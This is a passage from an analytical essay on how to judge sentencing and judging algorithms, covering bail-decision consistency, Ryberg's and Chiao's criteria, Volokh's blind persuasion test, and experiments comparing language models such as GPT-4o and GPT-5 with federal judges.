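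The researchers compared actual decisions by matching cases with similar recorded facts. The same magistrate decided two similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. Unrecorded facts could explain some of the disagreement between magistrates, but they also affect pairs decided by the same magistrate. The gap is therefore reasonable evidence that the choice of magistrate affects the decision.

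Two magistrates who each refused personal bonds to 82.5% of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time, well above the 55% that Manchanda and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. Agreement as low as 55% suggests that some magistrates grant personal bonds far more often than others, unless the matched cases contained a more even mix of decisions than the full data. The magistrates probably also disagreed more than they would across all bail cases, because the study left out the cases that required no judgement.

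An algorithm could therefore decide cases much like one Houston magistrate but very differently from another. The researchers suggest using the rules from their study to train magistrates and make their decisions more consistent, but don't propose replacing any of them.

### Whether more uniform sentences are fairer

The legal scholar Vincent Chiao has proposed a tool to make sentences more consistent. As Ryberg describes it, the judge enters the facts of a case, and an algorithm predicts the sentence from what judges in that jurisdiction have given in similar cases. The judge may depart from the prediction, especially in unusual cases, and must give reasons for the sentence. The decision then becomes part of the data for later predictions. Chiao expects judges to give sentences closer to the average when they know what their colleagues do.

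Ryberg accepts for the sake of argument that this would happen, but denies that it would necessarily make sentences fairer. The average itself may be wrong. Suppose four people commit the same burglary and get 10, 14, 18 and 22 months, an average of 16. With the tool they get 15, 15, 17 and 17, which is also an average of 16. If each deserved 6 months, they serve a total of 40 undeserved months with or without the tool. The tool only shifts six of those months from the two who would have received the longest sentences to the other two.

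The result changes if the deserved sentence lies within the original range. If each of the four deserved 14 months, the sentences would be wrong by a total of 16 months without the tool and 8 with it. Ryberg's objection is therefore strongest where nearly all sentences for a crime are too long or nearly all are too short. He thinks many are too long, and cites several theorists of desert who agree.

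It also assumes that each undeserved month is equally bad. If the twelfth undeserved month is worse than the first, the tool is an improvement even when everyone deserves 6 months, because it prevents the largest excesses. Ryberg says he knows of nobody who has defended this view. The view seems more natural than he allows, since many people would rather have ten prisoners each serve a month too long than have one serve ten months too long.

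Suppose two men commit the same theft and each deserves six months, but the first gets six and the second gets twelve. Raising the first man's sentence to twelve would treat them equally, but it would wrong him and do nothing for the second. Giving both nine months would also treat them equally, but the total undeserved time would still be six months, and two men would be over-punished instead of one. The best solution is to give both six months, but an algorithm given only the two past sentences can't find it, because those sentences don't show which one is right.

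Retributivists distinguish between ordinal proportionality, which concerns how sentences compare with one another, and absolute proportionality, which concerns how severe each should be. The two nine-month sentences satisfy ordinal but not absolute proportionality. Ordinal proportionality might still matter in its own right, and Ryberg asks how much. It can't always take priority, because a court that had given one petty thief 20 years would then have to give the next one 20 years too, even if both deserved two months' probation.

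It also seems wrong for absolute proportionality always to come first, because even a tiny reduction in the average excess would then justify any amount of inequality between offenders. A court would have to weigh absolute proportionality against equality, and Ryberg has found nobody who explains how.

The late legal scholar Dan Markel gave equality more importance. He argued against mercy, as Hessick (2026) describes, on the grounds that if everyone is entitled to the same liberties, it is hard to justify reducing punishment for some offenders and not for others. This gives the man serving twelve months a serious complaint, which is a reason to shorten his sentence. But the argument provides no reason to lengthen the first thief's sentence, because he deserved six months and therefore received no mercy.

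A court could design a tool that shows judges the usual sentence only when they are about to exceed it. This would reduce disparity without making anyone's sentence longer. It would be a mistake if the usual sentence were too lenient, so the choice of design depends on whether the court thinks overly harsh sentences are worse than overly lenient ones.

Equality may also matter because of its effects. If people see that courts treat similar offenders differently, they may lose respect for the courts. Ryberg replies that the public is more likely to notice patterned disparity, such as harsher sentences for a minority, than random disparity. A consequentialist may even want different sentences for the same crime if one offender is more dangerous. Whether uniform sentencing has better effects is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary from place to place.

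### Improving on present practice

In a later essay, Chiao uses judges as a baseline. He argues that a court should compare the algorithm with current practice, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. This standard favors algorithms more than the indistinguishability criterion does, because a departure from judges' decisions can count as an improvement. It also rules out rejecting an algorithm for faults that judges have to a greater degree.

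Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, agree that a gradual improvement would be worthwhile, but argue that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal it aims at. If an algorithm gives burglars ten months where judges gave twelve, comparing the two shows only that the algorithm's sentence is shorter.

The reply is right about that case but too strong as a general claim. We can know that one sentence is better than another without knowing which would be perfect. Under nearly every theory of punishment, it would be better to remove the two months that came from a judge's prejudice, whatever the theory implied about the remaining six. Chiao needs only a reason to prefer one of two sentences, and an agreed fault such as racial bias is one. Once both the judge and the algorithm are free of agreed faults, he does need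 something closer to an ideal.

Van Wingerden and Plesničar propose asking whether humans or machines are better able to make a legitimate sentencing decision. In *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine*, a Leiden Law Blog post about the chapter, they add that a sentence also conveys a moral message to the offender, the victim and society. A judge can deliver that message as one moral agent to another, which they think a machine may never be able to do. On this view, two identical sentences could differ in value depending on whether a judge or a machine imposed them.

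### Whether judges are persuaded

The American law professor Eugene Volokh would also have judges assess the machine, but he would not require it to reach the decisions they reach. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that we should in principle accept a machine as a judge if its written opinions persuade experienced readers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. He described a blind competition along these lines:

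1. The machine and about ten average judges write opinions on the same ten or so cases.
2. A panel of about ten experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them.
3. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average judge.

Volokh names the test after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. The machine only has to match the average judge, because a court would otherwise employ one. For a supreme court, the machine would be compared with the usual candidates.

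To reach a decision, the machine would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion it expected a given panel to find most persuasive. Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness as the test because people disagree about what is correct, and even one reader may think that several answers are defensible. He expressly includes the proper sentence among such questions.

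This test has an advantage over counting matches because it avoids Ryberg's objection about the eight months. The machine can produce an opinion supporting six months, and the panel can prefer it to the biased judge's opinion. The standard changes from what judges do in a busy courtroom to what they approve after reading the arguments without knowing who or what wrote them.

But persuasion is an imprecise test of a sentence's length. A good writer could probably persuade the same reader that eight months is right for a burglary or, on another day, that ten is. The machine might then give eight months to one burglar and ten to another who was equally guilty, with a convincing opinion for each. A panel that read the cases separately would not notice the inconsistency. Somebody would have to compare similar cases, as the Houston study did.

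The panel might also prefer the machine's decisions because its opinions are better written, even if the sentences it imposes are worse. To control for this, the same program could write one opinion for the judge's sentence and another for its own, and the panel could choose between the two. The choice would then depend less on style and more on the sentence.

Volokh anticipates the worry that a persuasive machine could manipulate people. He replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates and can recognise an improper appeal to emotion. He asks what more we could reasonably want if a panel of such judges accepts an opinion's reasoning. This is a fair answer to the worry about rhetorical tricks, but less convincing for errors that the panel shares with the judges it is assessing. Retired judges who gave burglars eight-month sentences throughout their careers may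 find an opinion imposing eight months persuasive because the number is familiar.

For questions of fact, Volokh uses a different standard. He would give the machine and human judges recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers know who is lying, perhaps because decisive evidence came to light later. The machine would have to find the truth at least as often as the judges. No such evidence could establish the right length for a prison sentence, but a reader can still check an opinion for some errors. If the statute allows at most five years, a six-year sentence is unlawful even if the opinion persuades the whole panel.

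## The law as the standard

Because judges make mistakes, a court might measure an algorithm against the law instead of against judges. By this standard, the better decision-maker is the one that more often reaches the result the law requires. An algorithm can then outperform a judge, which is impossible when her own decisions are the benchmark. Appeal courts already apply this standard to lower courts when they reverse a decision because the judge got the law wrong.

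Someone still has to establish what the law requires in each test case. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran addressed this by reusing two experiments in which American federal judges had decided simulated cases, one an appeal in a war crimes trial and the other a lawsuit over a car accident. Neither case involves sentencing, but in both, language models and judges answered the same legal question using much the same materials.

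### The war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The briefs concentrated on one legal issue that was easy to understand. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which varied in whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic.

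*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The defendant's personal traits had no legal relevance, so a judge who followed only the law would have decided the same way whoever the defendant was. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant, but the judges' decisions varied strongly with how sympathetic the defendant was and not with the precedent. Of the two, only the precedent affected the students' decisions.

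Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it act more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, one who decides by legal rules alone. Legal realists have long argued that human judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and the social setting of a case.

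The experiment measured what influenced the decisions, but nobody scored them as right or wrong. Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. That seems right about sympathy but is less clear about the precedent, which Spamann and Kloehn describe as weak. A court can have good legal reasons not to follow a weak precedent, and a model strongly affected by one may be giving it too much weight. The size of the sympathy effect is also uncertain, because only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions.

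Posner sees the resemblance to students as a warning. In a 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but mainly because students lack experience. A model could share their formalism without their other shortcomings. The experiment also doesn't explain why judges differ from students. Lawyers may learn over a career when a rule leads to injustice, or they may become less careful once nobody is grading them.

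### The car accident

In the other experiment, decisions could be scored. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. Both parties lived in the same state, either Kansas or Nebraska, and the accident happened in the other. The suit was in a third state, either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The choice affected how much the victim could recover, because one state's law capped damages and the other's allowed full compensation.

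Wyoming's rule for such cases is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota instead uses a standard, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. A rule settles the matter once the judge knows the facts, while a standard requires her to weigh them. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

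Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 for *Silicon Formalism* (2026). According to the French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, they counted a decision as correct in Wyoming if it applied the law of the state where the accident happened, and in South Dakota if it applied the law of the parties' home state. The case had four versions, not counting the variations in sympathy.

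| Court | Accident state | Home state of both parties | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Has a cap | Has no cap | Capped damages |
| Wyoming | Has no cap | Has a cap | Full compensation |
| South Dakota | Has a cap | Has no cap | Full compensation |
| South Dakota | Has no cap | Has a cap | Capped damages |

GPT-5 was correct every time, and the judges were correct in 52% of cases. *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech computing magazine Computertrends, lists the scores of the other models Posner and Saran tested. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would be correct about half the time.

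In this experiment, which used an ordinary lawsuit, sympathy affected neither GPT-5 nor the judges. In the earlier one, which used a war crimes appeal, it swayed the judges but not the model tested. Anyone who thinks sympathy generally sways judges has to explain why it affected them only in the war crimes appeal.

### Mistakes or discretion

The obvious explanation is that the judges often got the law wrong, but they may instead have seen where the law led and used their discretion to avoid an unjust result. A Washington Post column about the war crimes experiment, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described these alternatives as "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom."

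Some evidence supports each reading of the car accident results. The judges made occasional factual or legal errors, according to the report of Posner's lecture. In a summary for a blog post by Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann also note that judges in South Dakota tended to apply the law of the place of the accident, as most American courts did before the 1960s. A judge who applies the old rule in a state that has replaced it seems to have made a mistake.

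Many judges, however, awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap, as Klerman and Spamann reported in their 2021 working paper. A judge might well think it unfair for an injured person to receive less because of which side of a state line the crash happened on. Posner and Saran warn against concluding that the judges were careless. They say that under a standard, apparent inconsistency may reflect a deliberate effort to avoid results that seem morally or socially wrong, and they consider this a strength of human judges, though it looks like a weakness.

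The score of 52% can't settle which reading is right. Imagine three judges who each decide many cases, divided equally among the four versions in the table:

- One always applies the law of the place of the accident. She is correct in both Wyoming versions and wrong in both South Dakota ones.
- Another always awards full compensation because she thinks the cap is unjust. She is correct in the two versions where full compensation counts as correct.
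- The third decides by tossing a coin.

The first two score exactly 50%, and the third will come close. GPT-4.1 also scored 50%, but few people would take that as evidence of better judgment.

Separate results for each version would help to tell these judges apart. But even if they showed that a judge always awarded full compensation, we would still have to decide whether she should. Her discretion is easier to defend in South Dakota, where the standard calls for judgement, than in Wyoming, where the rule allows none. Klerman and Spamann found some bias towards plaintiffs in both states, and a Wyoming judge who knowingly gave an injured plaintiff more than the law allowed was overriding it.

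The absence of a sympathy effect also counts against the discretion reading, at least in its most attractive form, in which judges bend the law to spare deserving people. Judges doing that should have bent it more for the sympathetic party. A general preference for full compensation looks more like disagreement with damages caps, and so with the legislature that enacted them.

In South Dakota, the "correct" answer also depends on Klerman and Spamann's assumption that the standard requires the law of the parties' common home state. That may be the best reading, but a test based on the most significant relationship leaves more room for argument than one based on where two cars collided. If some judges had a defensible reason to choose the other state's law, they made no legal error, and GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows only that its answers matched the researchers' reading of the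 standard.

The judges' behaviour in the war crimes appeal is harder to see as wisdom, because whether a lower court applied the law correctly doesn't depend on whether the defendant is likeable. At sentencing, however, some facts that make a defendant sympathetic, such as remorse, may be legally relevant, and a judge who ignored them could be breaking the law. A model whose decisions are unaffected by sympathy could therefore follow the law more closely than human judges in appeals but less closely in sentencing.

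### Following the law or doing justice

If the models were formalistic only because of their instructions, a court could tell them to consider justice too. Katz and Zamir (2026) tested something close to this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments used short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation, and produced about 50,000 decisions.

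The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Suppose a tenant misses the deadline for an appeal by one day because she was in hospital. The finding could mean that a model told to follow the law would reject her appeal, while a model told to do justice would accept it, perhaps even if she had been a year late. Many judges would accept an appeal that was a day late for a good reason but not one that was a year late. With the models, the outcome depends mainly on the instruction, so whoever writes it makes the value judgement for all the cases at once.

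Other changes to the prompt had less effect. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding the cases themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The result for precedents is surprising because the precedent in the war crimes appeal strongly affected GPT-4o. Precedents may have added nothing here because the short cases already contained a clear rule.

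Contracts show a similar pattern. Katz's research page at Bar-Ilan University, *AI and the Law*, describes experiments in which one party to a contract suffers genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the other party's losses. GPT-4o almost never shared losses. It treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally correct, which leaves no reason for the regret a person might feel when enforcing a contract strictly.

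These models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 was still formalist in the car accident case. Newer models behaved differently in a test that cast them as jurors. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors in controversial American criminal cases. The study kept the facts of each case fixed and varied the defendant's background, the defendant's courtroom statement and the juror's political ideology. The assigned ideology strongly affected how severe the verdicts were. Emotional appeals also affected the verdicts and could backfire, because the simulated jurors might treat them as a sign of guilt or inconsistency.

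Wu's results show that a model can respond to things other than the law when it is given a role that encourages this. Wu gave the jurors their ideologies, so the results don't show that a model acting as a judge would do the same. But they are a reason not to treat formalism as a fixed property of language models. A court that relied on a model to be formalist would have to test that model with the court's own instructions, and test it again after every update.

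### Who decides what the law means

In the car accident case, the doctrines determined which facts the judge should look for. In many other cases, the parties disagree about what the words of a law mean. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber pointed a gun at a convenience store cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the man. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked three language models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Their answers consistently included tangible force, through bodily contact or some device, as a requirement. This supports the robber's argument that pointing a gun is not enough.

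Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, discuss this case and object to the practice. They criticize a form of textualism, the view that judges should give the words of a law their ordinary meaning. Its supporters hope that language models, which are trained on billions of words of everyday text, can identify that meaning more objectively than a judge can. Pruss and Allen reply that meaning depends on context, and that choosing the relevant context is a value judgement.

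Their best example is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 case about a 1964 law that forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. Two textualist justices of the US Supreme Court disagreed about whether the law protects gay employees. Neil Gorsuch argued that it does, because an employer that fires a man for being attracted to men punishes him for something it would accept in a woman. Samuel Alito argued that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the law that way. A model might estimate quite accurately how people understood the law in 1964, but the justices disagreed about whether that mattered.

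It is also unclear how anyone could check a model's answer. Prominent textualists say ordinary meaning is what a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand, not what any actual person thinks. Engel and McAdams, who support the method, tested different prompts about a sign reading "no vehicles in the park". They settled on one whose answers were close to those people gave in a survey about whether bicycles, ambulances and other things are vehicles. Pruss and Allen respond that Engel and McAdams had chosen the correct outcome in advance and adjusted the questions until the model reproduced it.

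Even a perfect prediction of public opinion would not satisfy Pruss and Allen, because it would let a poll, including any prejudices of the people polled, decide what the law is. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English might be the most useful way to settle the meaning of a statute. If a court did this in *Deleon*, the respondents' feelings about armed robbers could partly determine the length of a man's sentence.

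In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) identify a reliability gap, because small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's answer, and an epistemic gap, because nobody has shown that the answers measure legal meaning. Closing one gap doesn't close the other. A large, careful survey of people who buy breakfast cereal would give a stable estimate of the sun's temperature, but it would measure only what those people believe. They also argue that a persuasive opinion doesn't prove legal reasoning, which is a serious objection to a blind test of persuasiveness like Volokh's.

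GPT-5's perfect score suggests that newer models have narrowed the reliability gap, at least for questions that a known doctrine answers, but it does little to narrow the epistemic gap. The researchers could grade the car accident decisions because they had already settled what the law required. In *Bostock*, the justices disagreed about what the law required, so an examiner who marked Gorsuch correct and Alito wrong would only be taking a side.

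Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, add that private interests shape the models. A company that adjusts its model for commercial reasons could change the model's answers about what a criminal statute means, and the judge and the defendant might not notice.

Defenders of the models can point out that judges' intuitions about language are imperfect too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses data on disputed questions about everyday terms, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. On average, the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer, while a typical individual was 21 to 23 points away. If the average human answer were 60%, a 20-point error would put a model at 40% or 80%, and 40% is on the opposite side of 50% from the human answer.

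A model is therefore about as good a guide to public opinion on such questions as one randomly chosen person. This is a fair reply to people who think the judge should consult her own intuition, but it is a weak reason to treat the model as a survey of the public.

The law sometimes deliberately has judges apply ordinary people's views, as when they must decide what a "reasonable person" would have done. Law and computer science researchers at Duke University tested chatbots on this standard. They performed well in some areas but showed worrying trends, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

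As Pruss and Allen acknowledge, most of their argument also applies to human textualists. A judge who picks one dictionary definition over another also makes a value judgement and presents it as a fact about language. The argument therefore gives little reason to prefer a judge's reading to a model's. It does justify distrusting any claim that a model found the correct reading because it has no values of its own.

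### Consistency as a value

A supporter of the formalist model could accept that legal meaning is often disputed and still argue that applying settled rules consistently is valuable in itself. Critics of the modern approach to choice of law make this argument against open-ended standards, which they think give judges too much freedom to favour one side. Under a clear rule, people can predict the result and settle without a trial. Two people who have the same accident are also treated the same, whichever judge they get.

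Democracy is another reason to use the law as the standard. If the legislature has capped damages, a judge who ignores the cap replaces its decision with her own, and voters can't easily remove a federal judge. This also answers the objection that uniform sentencing may only spread a mistake more evenly. An enacted rule, even a bad one, has an authority that an average of past sentences lacks. If courts enforced a bad rule every time, its effects would be easier to see and the legislature might repeal it sooner, although people who came to court before then would still be harmed.

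The argument is strongest for rules like Wyoming's. When the law tells a judge to weigh the circumstances, a decision-maker who ignores them is consistent but is not following the law. Katz and Zamir found much less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's. They say consistency is generally a virtue but has drawbacks. One is that a model that misreads a standard will probably misread it the same way for everybody.

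In an article reviewed in Jotwell, Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "codified justice", the routine application of standardised procedures, from "equitable justice", in which a judge considers the individual case within recognised limits. A legislature can choose how much of each to have by writing rules or standards. Measuring a model by its agreement with the law makes sense only if the test reflects that choice, so in some cases the correct answer must be that the judge may decide either way.

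### Decisions inside a legal range

Sentencing laws often allow a range of punishments. Suppose a statute sets the punishment for burglary at one to five years in prison. One algorithm gives every burglar eighteen months, another gives every burglar four years, and a third picks a term between one and five years at random. If the statute requires nothing more, all three are legally correct 100% of the time. Yet for every hundred burglars, the second algorithm imposes 250 more years in prison than the first.

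Real sentencing law usually requires more than this. It may require the court to consider the offender's record or the harm to the victim, and it may allow appeals against clearly excessive sentences. An algorithm that picked numbers at random would then break the law, and one that gave everybody four years might too. But a law that requires a judge to consider remorse seldom specifies how much remorse should reduce the sentence. In *Deleon*, too, a court that has decided whether pointing a gun counts as physical restraint still has to choose a sentence.

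For legal questions with no single correct answer, Katz proposes judging a system by its accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Accuracy can't be used to compare sentences within a legal range, and the algorithm that gives everybody four years is perfectly consistent. But it is obviously insensitive, because it ignores differences between burglars. To test for sensitivity, somebody has to decide which differences should count. If one man burgled a house to pay for heroin and another to pay for a holiday, a judge might lawfully give the addict a shorter sentence on the grounds that he had less control over what he did, or a longer one on the grounds that he is more likely to do it again.

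## Theories of punishment as the standard

Suppose the law allows a judge to sentence a burglar to anything from one to five years. The judge needs a reason to choose one term over another, and philosophers have developed theories of punishment partly to supply such reasons. A court could therefore use the best of these theories to assess an algorithm. Under what Ryberg calls the penal ethical criterion, algorithm α is preferable to algorithm β if and only if α is better than β at determining sentences that accord with our best ethical theory of punishment. The same test could compare an algorithm with a judge and, unlike the indistinguishability criterion, it would allow the algorithm to do better than the judge.

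Ryberg thinks the criterion comes close to a truism. He has already set aside cost, transparency and other side effects, so only the sentences remain to compare, and it is hard to see how an algorithm that gives ethically better sentences could be the worse one. But he objects that nobody can yet apply the criterion to a realistic choice. Theorists disagree about which theory of punishment is best, and even if they agreed, no one could derive a specific sentence in months from the main theories.

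### No agreed theory

Utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, was the dominant theory of punishment for much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Many philosophers regarded retributivism as barbaric, but it revived in the early 1970s and dominated the field for several decades. Ryberg describes the field today as more diverse than ever. Retributivists have developed the idea of desert in many ways, and some theorists combine it with consequentialist aims. Others hold that offenders forfeit some of their rights, that punishment is a form of self-defence, or that offenders should compensate their victims. Abolitionists reject punishment altogether.

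These theories need not all support the same sentences. An algorithm that ordered every burglar to repay his victim, without sending him to prison, might be excellent if the purpose of punishment is compensation, but far too lenient if burglars deserve prison.

In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) defends fully automated sentencing in principle and responds to this problem. He points out that judges face it too, since their sentences also depend on some theory of punishment. He suggests weighting the sentence each theory recommends by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose one theory has a 45% chance of being true and recommends 30 days in prison, another has a 30% chance and recommends 180 days, and a third has a 25% chance and recommends 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days.

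None of the three theories supports 101 days, but it might be a sensible hedge, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. It is the average, which is the best compromise if the badness of a mistake grows with the square of its size. If every day too many or too few is equally bad, the sentence with the lowest expected badness is 135 days. If a day too many is twice as bad as a day too few, it is 30 days. Thomsen acknowledges that theories differ on this, and says that many of them treat over-punishment as the worse error. A court therefore needs a view about how to weigh mistakes, as well as the probabilities.

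### From a theory to a number of months

If everyone were a consequentialist, a court choosing between six and seven months for a burglar would need to know the effects of the seventh month. It might deter other people, and it keeps the burglar off the streets for longer, but it also harms him and might make him more likely to reoffend later. Ryberg says that the evidence often can't settle a choice this fine.

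Suppose, for example, that 40% of burglars reoffend within two years if they serve six months, and 39.5% if they serve seven. To detect that difference with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a researcher would have to randomly assign about 150,000 burglars to each sentence. The trial would still not measure any effect on people who decided not to burgle because they had heard about the longer sentences.

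A consequentialist can act on her best estimate without waiting for such a trial. If the half-point guess is right, 200 burglars would each serve an extra month to prevent one of them from reoffending. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, the median respondent thought a single day in jail was as bad as a burglary. By that valuation, an extra month would have to prevent about thirty burglaries per burglar imprisoned to be worthwhile, so six months looks clearly better than seven. Someone who thought burglary much worse, or expected the longer sentence to deter many other people, could still prefer seven. The evidence is thin, as Ryberg says, but how much that matters depends on how the court values a month in prison.

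Retributivists don't need evidence about reoffending, but most of their work on how much to punish concerns ordinal proportionality, which ranks sentences without setting how severe any of them should be. Ryberg notes that a system could satisfy it while fining murderers $100, as long as it fined all other offenders less.

*Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (Bračanović, 2025) describes the sentencing table in the American Federal Sentencing Guidelines of the late 1980s. The table combines 43 levels of offence with six categories of criminal history, and each of its 258 cells contains a range of sentences. If somebody doubled every number in the table, more serious offences would still carry longer sentences, so ordinal proportionality gives no reason to prefer the original table to the doubled one.

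The retributivists Kleinig and Scheid proposed anchoring the scale by ranking all crimes by seriousness and all punishments by severity, then matching the ends of the two lists, so that the most serious crime gets the most severe punishment and the most trivial crime gets the mildest. The sentences in between depend heavily on what counts as the most severe punishment. Suppose there are ten grades of crime, burglary is fourth from the bottom, and sentences rise in equal steps from nothing. A burglar gets ten years if the top sentence is 30 years, but one year and eight months if it is five years. The ranking doesn't require equal steps either, so the sentence for burglary could fall almost anywhere between the sentences for the grades on either side.

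Von Hirsch, Davis and Lippke have defended other approaches. Ryberg, who has criticised such theories at length, says that they only outline a method and don't give precise sentences, and that critics have attacked all of them heavily. An outline can help rule out extremes, but a court choosing between two plausible algorithms has usually done that already.

### When every sentence is too long

Theorists who can't say whether a thief should get four months or five often agree that courts punish many offenders much too severely. Ryberg therefore considers a simpler test, the over-punishment criterion, under which α is preferable to β if and only if α's sentences are more lenient.

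The range of acts that are crimes provides some of the support for this criterion, because any punishment is too much for an act that should not be a crime. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak calls over-criminalisation the most pressing problem with the criminal law today.

Other support comes from Michael Tonry, a criminologist who reviewed research on crime prevention. He concluded that there is little or no reason to think harsher punishments deter more than milder ones. He also found that keeping people locked up for long terms is an ineffective way to prevent crime, and that prison makes many offenders more likely to reoffend. He infers that courts should send few offenders to prison, and for shorter terms.

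Retributivists reach a similar conclusion by asking what offenders deserve. Richard Singer would reserve prison for the most serious crimes and keep even those terms fairly short. Jeffrie Murphy argues that consistent retributivists would punish less, and more decently, than courts now do. Von Hirsch thinks prison terms should seldom exceed five years, even for the gravest crimes. By that standard, sentences in every Western country would be too long.

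The agreement between people with such different theories is impressive, but some of their conclusions are better supported than others. Tonry's rest on studies that others can check, while the retributivists' depend on judgements about what people deserve, and voters and legislators who judge more harshly would not accept them. The evidence also concerns the general level of punishment, so courts may still punish some crimes too lightly.

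Where the premise holds, though, the criterion can settle cases that seemed impossible to decide. Anyone who thinks the Malaysian system's ten months and the magistrate's twelve were both far too long for Denis Modili can say the system did better, without knowing the right sentence.

Taken literally, the criterion would favour an algorithm that released every murderer with a warning. It makes sense only when the algorithm's sentence and the judge's are both more severe than the right one. Ryberg expects this to be the usual case, because algorithms with any chance of adoption will recommend roughly the sentences courts give now. He thinks very few decision-makers would accept an algorithm built on von Hirsch's five-year limit, which would radically change sentencing.

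### Three offenders

The over-punishment criterion does not determine which algorithm is better when each is harsher for at least one offender. Ryberg gives an example with three offenders in which every sentence is too severe.

| Months in prison | Offender A | Offender B | Offender C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm α | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm β | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 |

Ryberg says that, to his knowledge, modern retributivists have offered no guidance on which is better. One could count the offenders who do better under each algorithm. Every sentence is too long, so the shorter one is always closer to what the offender deserves, and α gives the shorter sentence to two of the three. One could instead add up the undeserved months. β's total is one month lower whatever the three deserve, because its sentence is three months shorter for B and one month longer for each of A and C.

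Both methods make doubtful assumptions. Counting offenders treats all gains and losses as equal, whatever their size. Adding up months treats an extra month as equally bad for someone whose sentence is already far too long and for someone whose sentence is nearly right. A third method squares each person's excess before adding, so that large excesses count for more. The result depends on what the offenders deserve, which Ryberg's example does not specify, so the next table uses two possible sets of deserved terms.

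| Deserved months (A, B, C) | Excess under α | Excess under β | Sum of squares, α | Sum of squares, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 7 | 1, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 1, 2.5, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4 | 3, 0.5, 5 | 32.25 | 34.25 |

β wins easily with the first set because α gives B four undeserved months and nobody else has a comparable excess. α wins narrowly with the second set because C now has the most undeserved time and β adds to it. Raising C's excess from four months to five adds 9 to the sum, whereas raising it from one to two adds only 3.

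Ordinal proportionality doesn't consistently favor α or β either. In the first set, A and B deserve the same punishment, and β comes closer to treating them equally than α, which gives B a sentence twice as long as A's. In the second set, B deserves more punishment than A. α keeps all three in the right order, but β gives A a longer sentence than B.

So it matters whether anyone has reason to square the excess. Ryberg knew of nobody who had defended doing so, but Thomsen, citing the philosopher Göran Duus-Otterström, reports that many theories of just sentencing hold that the badness of a departure grows faster than its size. Squaring is only one way to express that idea, and cubing would give large excesses even more weight. A retributivist who accepted the idea would still have to say how fast the badness grows.

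### Training on past sentences

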